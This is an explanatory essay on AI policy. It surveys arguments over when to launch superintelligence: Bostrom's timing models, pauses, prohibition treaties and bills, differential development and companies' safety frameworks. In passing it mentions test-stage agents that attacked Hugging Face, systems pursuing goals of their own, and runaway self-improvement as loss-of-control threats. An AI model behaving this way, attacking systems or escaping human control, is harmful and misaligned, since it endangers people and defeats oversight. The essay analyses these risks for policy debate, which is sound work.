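Few people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes 1,400 more years worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 more years worth about 18. The highest risk worth taking in the choice between now and never then falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also makes the 1,400-year figure, which some readers complained was arbitrary, matter much less, because at 3% even an endless life is worth only 33 undiscounted years.

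He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes people more eager to get there. Finally, because most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, he uses a function from health economics in which each additional year is worth a little less than the one before. The table adds these changes one at a time.

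| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | Now | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good | Now | Now | 6.7 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that such adjustments leave the basic pattern intact, which is true of the right-hand column. But in the middle column, the best date moves from today to 29 years away and back as the assumptions change, and nobody knows how good life after superintelligence would be. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

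Impatience can favour either an earlier or a later launch. If superintelligence only lengthened life, discounting would favour a later launch, because most of the extra years are far away. If it also made life much better, an impatient person would want the better life to begin soon. But with a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching immediately is wrong whenever the risk is above 34%, however good the future might be, because a better future is also a stronger reason to make sure of reaching it.

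### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers can build AGI, because researchers cannot yet study the systems that matter most. Once such a system exists, researchers can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". It would fade as researchers used up the most promising ideas.

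In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five more years and 2% from then on. The best plan is to pause once AGI exists, for 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50% and three years if it is 80%.

If the decision-maker could also make AGI arrive sooner, and the risk today were 20%, the best plan would be to build AGI at once instead of waiting the five years, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means moving quickly to the capability and then slowing down before deploying it widely.

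The advice depends on the size of the windfall, which is assumed. Amodei's view that researchers could learn little about alignment from the AI models of 2023 gives that assumption some support. But Bostrom's models also assume that all the danger comes at launch and that a system does no harm while it waits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. If a system can cause a catastrophe during testing, hurrying to reach that stage brings the danger forward, and the danger is already present when the valuable pause begins. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks his conclusions would carry over to a more gradual process.

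He also considers tests that reveal how dangerous a particular system is. The decision-maker starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and considers them equally likely. Each time research cuts the risk by a fifth, there is a new test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Such a test can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. It still improves the expected result, because the decision-maker can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures. The best plan is therefore to let the test results determine the launch date instead of fixing it in advance, which works only if the people in charge heed the results.

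Waiting would also be less harmful if medicine improved without superintelligence. If the death rate dropped to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI existed, the 1.3-year pause in the scenario above would grow to about six years. One critic objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although his main results assume there will be none. Bostrom agreed, in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that advances in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that progress so far had been slow. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to pause late.

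### How a pause could backfire

Even if a perfectly executed pause would help, Bostrom warns that a real one might do more harm than good. Among the ways this could happen are the following:

- The pause comes too early, people decide that it was pointless, and they refuse to pause again when it would be useful.
- Development moves to less scrupulous companies or countries. If the rules exempt national security, it may move into military programmes that the public cannot see.
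- Chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, so capabilities leap forward when the pause ends. Society will also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems.
- Governments build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause, and it pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
- A short moratorium hardens into a permanent ban. The people who control the date might always be healthy and fairly young, and each new group of them would have its own reasons to wait.

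The danger of a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom worries least about a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but might become bureaucratic or drive the work into the military. An international prohibition with effective inspection could avoid that, but would be harder to end if it were no longer needed. He sees more promise in a short-term agreement between the United States and China, under which inspectors would check that the largest data centres were idle.

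These possibilities come without probabilities, and they cannot all happen together. For example, a pause that only moves development elsewhere will not also prevent superintelligence for ever. The list is therefore more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy.

### Existing people or all future people

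A simplified example shows how much depends on the choice between the two ethical views. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and that safety research reduces this continuously according to P(t) = 0.2e^(−0.3t). Something else may cut the wait short, with a probability of about m each year. The aim is to maximise the chance of getting to the launch and surviving it:

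e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t)).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when P(t) = m/(m + 0.3).

On the person-affecting view, m is the rate at which people die of ordinary causes. At Bostrom's 2.5% a year, the launch should wait until the risk falls to 7.7%, which takes about 3.2 years. On the impersonal view, m includes only extinction from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic, because ordinary deaths do not end humanity's future. If that is 0.1% a year, the launch should wait until the risk falls to 0.3%, which takes about 13.7 years.

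| Launch after | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3.2 years | 85.2% | 92.0% |
| 13.7 years | 70.8% | 98.3% |

The date that is best for humanity's future is worse for the average living person than launching immediately. The date that is best for that person leaves humanity with an 8% chance of extinction. (With the actual death rate of 0.75%, the person-affecting wait would be seven years, and the conflict would be milder.)

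Slower safety research widens the gap between how long the two views say to wait. If the risk decays at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the best wait on the person-affecting view drops to zero, because the added safety no longer makes up for the deaths during the wait. On the impersonal view, the best wait grows to 30 years. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore hear the same disappointing news about alignment and disagree over whether to launch at once or wait for a generation.

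*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) arrives at the same condition by weighing the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against the continuing dangers from which it could protect humanity. In the model, humanity should wait while the chance of a safe launch is growing proportionally faster than those other dangers accumulate, and launch when the two rates are equal. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the illustration above, such a risk would be worth taking if other causes of extinction amounted to 1% a year, since the best time to launch would then be when the risk had fallen to 3.2%. The impersonal view therefore does not favour waiting for ever. Someone who thinks pandemics or nuclear war are likely to end civilisation soon has a reason to hurry, whichever view they take.

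Binder also worried that selfish actors, who want to live to enjoy the benefits, would rationally accept larger risks. Spreading safety techniques might then fail to reduce the total risk, presumably because such actors would launch sooner if their systems were safer.

The classic statement of the impersonal argument is Bostrom's own "Astronomical Waste" (2003). If humanity eventually spreads through space, the future could contain so many people that each year of delay prevents an immense number of lives from being lived. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades uses up very little of the available time, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because 1% of a billion years is ten million years.

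Neither view is obviously right. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley describes intuitions on both sides. It seems wrong to ignore future lives, because they could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives valuable. Yet if nobody creates a happy person, no existing person is worse off, so it is hard to say who has been wronged. A critic of Bostrom's paper objected that, by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity might not have survived.

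Bostrom replied that he did not consider the person-affecting view correct as a whole, but treated it as one of several ethical views that each get some influence in a "moral parliament". He also argued that governments behave more as though they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people. His critics answered that governments do plan for future generations when they store nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Research by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues partly supports both sides. When asked a plain question about catastrophes, most people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad, but many more did after thinking about the long-term consequences.

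A reader's comment below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* may offer the most informative result for anyone between the two views. The reader took Bostrom's basic model, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. They would expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, but the launch would move from 8 months away to 11 years away, when the risk would be about 6%. The case for launching within months therefore holds only for people who give future generations very little weight.

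### Wealth as a reason to hurry

Delay also postpones benefits other than longer life. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should keep using an AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much to them as the previous one, they should use the AI for 40 years. The total risk would be 33%, and they would be about 55 times richer if they survived. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the previous one, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. They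 should stop sooner in the second case because someone who already has a comfortable life gains little from a second house but would still lose everything by dying.

Jones also found that people should tolerate much larger risks if AI reduces mortality, because extra years of healthy life lose value more slowly than extra goods do. This is why Bostrom's argument depends so much on medicine. Without medical gains, the benefits of AI would be a weak reason for people in rich countries to accept a serious risk of extinction, although they might mean much more to the poor.

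Growth might even reduce the risk. "Existential Risk and Growth", which Leopold Aschenbrenner first circulated in 2020 and later developed with the economist Philip Trammell, describes a "time of perils" when humanity can destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. It argues that faster growth shortens this period. Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety, because as they get richer they gain less from further consumption and have a better future to protect.

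For example, a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to 40% over 50 years. If faster growth shortens the dangerous period to 25 years, the total is 22%. Even if the faster pace raised the yearly risk to 1.5%, the total would be only 31%.

This argument works for dangers that accumulate with time, such as the yearly chance that somebody uses an existing weapon, but much less well for a danger that comes from taking a particular step. If launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk, launching it sooner doesn't reduce that risk and leaves less time for research that could. The argument also assumes that richer societies will spend more on safety. We can't tell from a growth model whether AI companies do so as they grow, because that depends on how they choose to act.

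### Who would gain, and who agreed?

The most disturbing objection to Bostrom's simple model builds on a footnote, which says that the probability of doom could also represent the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader asked what would follow if a launch were certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and gave the rest 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be slightly higher than it is now, just as it would be with a gamble that had a 97% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Almost everyone would condemn the killing, but anyone who cares at all about the future should think the gamble even worse, because the killing would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild.

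Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that a random massacre produces extremely unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases. But a milder form of the objection applies to his more elaborate models. In the one with diminishing returns, if a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the best time to launch comes when the risk is still 48%.

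The averages also don't show who would get the longer lives. Suppose only 1% of people receive the treatments and live for 1,400 years, while everyone else still has 40. Average life expectancy would be 53.6 years, so by the simple rule a launch would be worth a 25% risk of killing everyone. Yet 99% of people would face that risk for no extra years of life. Bostrom treats who benefits as outside the scope of his paper, but his conclusions depend on the benefits being widely shared.

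Bostrom examines how the best launch date varies from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so a policy that gave priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier date. Bostrom doubts that the elderly would accept the objection that people who have lived for 70 years have already had a full life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up no more than one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He argues that family ties make less difference than one might expect, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

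All of these models treat death as the worst outcome. Several readers pointed out that an AI might instead leave most people alive but permanently at the mercy of whoever controlled it. Including outcomes worse than death would make the best delay longer if further research or better institutions could make those outcomes less likely. The models would need to measure something other than years of life, because living longer under such conditions would add to the harm.

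In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach and accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse in advance. If critics call the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can say that they merely follow from the person-affecting view, while policymakers remember the advice to move quickly. Häggström also doubts that the calculations reflect what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks that building superintelligence should have the consent of a solid majority, but not of every person on Earth, since requiring that would amount to a ban.

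In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from the researcher Jan Kulveit, who said that the surgery analogy left out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not meet Häggström's demand, because a surgeon who has worked out that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs permission to perform it. Here the patients are the world's eight billion people, and Bostrom's own results imply that they would choose different dates.

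## What principles do advocates of caution propose, and where do they disagree?

Advocates of caution agreed on a set of principles for AI in January 2017, at the Future of Life Institute's meeting at Asilomar. Researchers and company founders discussed a long list of proposals and kept the 23 that at least 90% of those present supported. Signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Under these principles, development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and people should prepare for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. Systems designed to improve themselves recursively should be subject to strict safety and control measures, and superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.

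The companies behind those signatures now compete with one another, and people who accept all 23 principles want incompatible things. For example, a company may have trained a model but not yet released it or used it for research. If the company cannot rule out that the model would greatly speed up the building of its successor, people who accept the principles disagree about what the company should do next. This case is realistic, given how much Anthropic's research staff thought Mythos Preview sped up their work.

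The Asilomar principles leave this question open. The principle on self-improvement covers systems designed to improve themselves, and this company may only have set out to build a good programmer. If the principle applies anyway, the company must take strict measures, but it can choose which ones.

### Prohibition until conditions are met

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, the former White House adviser, among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts five Nobel laureates. The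 signatories may not all share the same concern, since the reasons given in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* range from lost jobs and liberties to human extinction.

Both conditions must be met before the ban is lifted. If scientists solved alignment but the public still objected, the ban would stay, which would satisfy Häggström's demand for consent. But the sentence doesn't specify who would measure scientific agreement or public support, or which systems count as superintelligence.

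Other supporters of prohibition propose limits that inspectors could check. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates*, proposes an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train a single model, and another on how fast it may run. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, suggests that the boundary between human-competitive and superhuman systems may lie near 10²⁵ operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. He thinks people could get nearly all the benefits they want from systems below the boundary, and could decide together later about any that need more. He cites human cloning and germ-line engineering as technologies that people could have pursued but mostly chose not to. Leading developers have since trained models well beyond 10²⁵ operations without humans losing control of the world, so the boundary must be higher or less sharp. After world leaders spoke at the United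 Nations in September 2026 about reining in the AI race, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) because they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty for such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At typical efficiency, 16 such chips would need about 18 days to reach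 the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Because better algorithms can make up for less computation, the treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

The argument for the treaty doesn't require Yudkowsky and Soares to be right. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since nuclear and other industries take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also think that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, and Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From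 Killing Humanity*, urge action without waiting for another warning.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought the idea to the US Congress in September 2026. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Offenders could face 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a system as superintelligent if it can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This definition is closer to what most people call AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill might therefore outlaw a product already on sale. Fortune's *‘It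 doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the threshold as exceeding human ability, which would cover far fewer systems.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence, though it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their safeguards fell behind. Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders told the Senate after the midterm elections he "would rather be safe than sorry". Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle applies here, because a ban would also harm people if it delayed cures.

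The four proposals would treat the company in the test case quite differently:

| Proposal | Where the line falls | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence, with no measure attached | Keep the model and even sell it, but not use it to build superintelligence |
| Aguirre | Caps on training computation and running speed | Give the model up if it was trained above the cap, and otherwise run it no faster than the limit |
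| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ training operations, and research towards superintelligence | Stop the work and admit inspectors |
| Sanders and Casar | Human-level performance across a broad range of tasks | Stop development until the agency has rules, then submit to review, or to the model's destruction if it falls under the ban |

Under the 2025 statement, the company could comply through several generations of models, each helping to build the next, and discover only afterwards that one of them had exceeded the statement's limit. The draft treaty avoids this because it is meant to halt development before any AI can automate AI research. The company would probably have broken the treaty by training the model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computation the treaty permits.

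A prohibition might also prevent the research needed to end it. If scientists can learn to control very capable systems only by studying systems nearly as capable, a ban that lasts until they reach a consensus could last forever. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so researchers could still experiment on those. That reply would have been weak in 2023, but it is stronger now if Amodei is right that current models show many of the things that can go wrong.

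### Speeding up protection

In 2002, Bostrom suggested a less drastic principle, which he called differential technological development. He argued that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper, which included technologies that make a risky technology safer, defend against its effects, or replace it. Under this principle, the order in which inventions arrive matters more than the overall speed, because a vaccine is worth far more if it exists a year before an engineered virus than if it arrives a year after.

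Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added a political argument to the idea in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He calls his version "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Buterin fears that a world government strong enough to suppress every dangerous technology would itself be dangerous, so he favours protection that people can use without anyone's permission, such as clean indoor air, vaccines and secure software. He still accepts some use of force. In a 2025 follow-up, he proposed first making users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would fit industrial-scale AI chips with a mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

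OpenAI has adopted part of this thinking. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises work on defences against any new pathogen and on using models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

The same research often produces both protective and dangerous work. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly as an alignment technique, but it also helped turn language models into very popular products. Claude Mythos could find software flaws for anyone who used it. Defences built against human misuse may also do little against an AI much more capable than their designers.

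In the test case, a supporter of differential development would want the company to use the model for alignment research and patching software, but not for work on its successor. This is attractive because the company can still use what it has built. But outsiders would find it hard to verify, since a better training method might help with both alignment and building the successor. If the model speeds up safety and capability research equally, the balance between them stays the same, while courts and legislatures have less time to respond. To improve the situation, the company has to favour safety work enough to more than offset any greater speedup the model gives to other work.

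### Joining the race to change it

Some people worried about AI have concluded that they should build it. OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge" of capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. Anthropic made a similar case in "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023). It argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to them, and that a company at the frontier has more say over industry norms and government policy.

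Amodei calls the hoped-for effect a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safeguard, its employees and customers value it, and rivals copy it so as not to look worse. Anthropic published its safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. A race to the top would produce this pattern, but the pattern proves little about the cause, because the British government had also pressed leading companies to publish safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, favours releasing risk management frameworks early and then iterating on them, because an imperfect framework in use is better than a perfect one that arrives too late.

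Critics answer that another careful company is also another competitor. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were all founded to build AGI, and founders of all four had warned of its dangers. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has suggested he takes part because the race would happen without him. Any entrant can give this reason, including the least careful one. Giella reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, yet Meta is building frontier models too. A frontier company may also be less enthusiastic about standards it does not set. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised Anthropic for persuading California legislators to drop a new advisory body, the Frontier Model Division, from SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill. He gave the company some credit for later judging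 the amended bill workable.

The 2018 Charter contained an unusual protection against such a race. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details were left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It is now unclear whether the promise still holds. OpenAI's principles of April 2026 do not mention it, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. Yet the Charter, including the promise, stayed on OpenAI's website after the new principles were published. In those principles, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding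 further". That would apply to OpenAI's own work, but it has no trigger and doesn't oblige the company to help a rival.

Saunders thought the promise mostly unrealistic even when he worked at OpenAI. The company would decide for itself whether a rival counted as value-aligned. A condition of OpenAI's restructuring may have more force. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the company's directors agree to consider only its mission when making decisions about safety and security.

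A company committed to careful participation would keep its new model, test it hard, strengthen its safeguards, publish what it learned and continue if the safeguards seemed adequate. Amodei's essays on pacing and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement add that everyone should be able to slow down together. The Charter, more unusually, would require a rival bound by the same promise to help the leading company if the new model put that company within two years of AGI and the rival judged it trustworthy. It does not require the leading company to stop.

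### Racing through a minefield

Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners. A runner who goes too fast may set one off, but one who walks may be overtaken by someone running. He calls these two dangers "action risk", in which a developer deploys a powerful system that turns out to pursue goals of its own, and "inaction risk", in which the developer holds back and a less careful one deploys something worse.

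He hopes cautious developers and governments can together contain incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by limiting the damage. The cautious ones would probably need powerful AI to do this, so he does not want them to simply quit. He wants them to spend heavily on alignment and security, demonstrate dangers to others, and negotiate deals that slow the race. He also wants them to share safety techniques widely but share almost nothing that would help others build powerful models. Once a system is safe enough, he thinks they should deploy it urgently, so that it can find security flaws or help with safety research before a more dangerous system appears.

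Karnofsky imagined a company much like the one in the test case, with a lead of six months to two years. It should secure the model's weights, warn governments and trusted competitors about what the model can do, and use the lead to make its systems safer. It should not assume that being ahead justifies speeding up or that fear justifies stopping. If containment failed and disaster seemed imminent, governments might have to shut down dangerous projects by cyberattack or the threat of military force.

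This position takes both dangers seriously, but it lets each developer decide which developers are careful. Two companies could both follow Karnofsky's advice while each regarded the other as the reckless one. He acknowledges the problem, warning that a developer will be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first. The plan also requires a lead long enough for negotiations and safety research, and Bostrom thinks that any current lead is only a few months.

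### Rules for people who may be wrong

Saunders wanted principles that would still work if his own judgement had gone astray. He spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams and left after losing trust in its leadership. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, looks back to the Manhattan Project, which some scientists joined to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first. Most of them stayed after that danger had passed. He proposes eight rules:

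1. Seek as broad and legitimate authority for a decision as circumstances allow.
2. Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. When racing, have an exit strategy.
4. Keep accurate intelligence about the race.
5. Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously attempt alternatives.
7. Do not give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
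8. Notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles.

The second rule comes with a ranking of evidence for safety. Mathematical proof would be best, but Saunders thinks it impossible for AI. Proof is followed by a precise theory of the technology, a safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, and extensive tests that try and fail to bring out dangerous abilities. Where catastrophe is possible, he considers it unacceptable to patch one dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, because nobody then knows how many similar faults remain. General impressions that a system seems fine rank last.

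Saunders would not let the company in the test case proceed on the grounds that "we cannot rule it out". The company should write down the risks and benefits to everyone, have independent reviewers check the analysis, and involve decision-makers who have no money or power at stake. If the evidence fell short, the company could stop making models more capable and work on making existing ones more reliable. That would be easier than closing the laboratory and would keep the staff employed.

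An early draft of OpenAI's safety framework listed fully autonomous AI research as a "Critical" risk because it could set off a runaway process of self-improvement. The draft did not specify whether OpenAI would release such a model. When Saunders and others asked the company to commit to not releasing one, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release it. OpenAI made the commitment, but its chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers on whether a model had become safe enough.

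The first rule, to seek broad authority, is the hardest to apply. In the discussion under *Principles for the AGI Race*, one sympathetic reader wanted it to be right but wasn't sure. Wide consultation takes time and can leak secrets, and legislators may approve something reckless. Saunders accepts such limits, but he thinks secrecy is a valid reason for them only when real intelligence points to a specific threat.

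### An older tradition

All of these positions treat the company's decision mainly as a question of risk. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) instead approaches AI as a question of safeguarding the human person. It is dated 15 May, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers against the harshness of industrial capitalism and insisted that employers must not treat people as mere instruments for making money. Leo XIV told cardinals in 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution.

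The comparison with *Rerum Novarum* adds to what a good answer to the test case must include. Even if a company showed that its model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it might still have to explain what the successor was for, whose work it would replace and whether those people had any say. Neither safety tests nor a treaty on computing power would settle those questions. The weakness of this approach is that a concern for human dignity can guide what people build, but engineers cannot use it to decide how much testing is enough.

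### The disagreements underneath

The evidence on a great many frontier models cannot rule out danger, so much depends on what happens when proof of safety is missing. Supporters of prohibition want development to stop until someone shows that it is safe. Saunders also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but he accepts a strong enough balance of benefits over risks because he doubts that anyone will be able to prove safety outright. A burden of proof that nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. Companies that take part in development usually use the evidence to decide which safeguards they need, and continue in the meantime. Karnofsky would compare the dangers of acting and waiting without favoring either at the outset.

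The burden of proof can also apply to claims about rivals. When a developer says it must hurry because a competitor is close behind, Saunders wants that claim checked. Otherwise, he warns, people end up racing against a threat that doesn't exist. A competitor may also be close only because it copies the leader, in which case it could not easily overtake. Even someone who thinks AI is fairly safe could accept this rule, since hurrying because of a false alarm wastes money and reduces safety without any benefit.

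The positions also differ greatly on how much risk is tolerable. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Saunders thinks one in 1,000 would probably have been too high. He believes the physicists' calculations had ruled out the danger beyond reasonable doubt, but a reader of his essay objected that Enrico Fermi and others had kept rechecking them until the day of the test. Scher and colleagues reject a 10% risk of extinction from AI, while under Bostrom's simplest model a 97% risk would be acceptable if the only alternative were never to launch it.

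Much of this gap comes from differences over whose lives to count. Saunders suggests that benefits might need to be ten times the harms. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 8.2 million expected deaths, so the benefits would have to be equivalent to saving about 82 million lives. About 62 million people die every year, so an AI that ended most deaths 16 months sooner would roughly pass his ten-to-one test at a level of risk he considers too high. His two rules of thumb are consistent only if the loss of future generations, or the wrong of imposing a risk without permission, adds a great deal to the harm.

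Whether a careful company reduces the danger by taking part is a factual question, though a very hard one. Suppose that without it, the other companies would build transformative AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, in which case the risk would be 10%. But joining also puts pressure on its rivals. If that raises their risk to 24%, the overall risk is 19.3%, and joining helps slightly. If it raises their risk to 26%, the overall risk is 20.7%, and joining makes things worse. If the rivals instead copy the company's safeguards and their risk falls to 16%, the overall risk falls to 14%.

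Believers in a race to the top expect a careful company to make its rivals more careful, while their critics expect it to make them more hurried. Nobody can observe how the race would have gone without that company. The spread of safety frameworks is some evidence for the first view, but it would be much stronger evidence if companies kept to those frameworks when doing so meant falling behind competitors.

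## What should a developer test before it goes on?

A company can keep to a safety framework only if it can tell when a model has reached one of the framework's triggers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 11 companies have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023. The companies all follow much the same steps. Staff name a harm, work out how a model could cause it, build a test for the ability involved, and try to get the model's best possible performance on that test. They compare the result with a capability threshold and add safeguards if the model has reached it. They then attack those safeguards to see whether they hold, before someone decides whether to go on.

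### From a harm to a test

Developers first write a threat model, because "biological weapons" is too vague to test for. A threat model describes who would do the damage, what stops them now and how an AI system would remove that obstacle. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has two for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known weapon. The other concerns a team with millions of dollars that wants to develop a new one but cannot recruit any of the few hundred specialists who know how. Each threat model needs its own test, because an AI system could help a novice a great deal and still be useless to the well-funded team.

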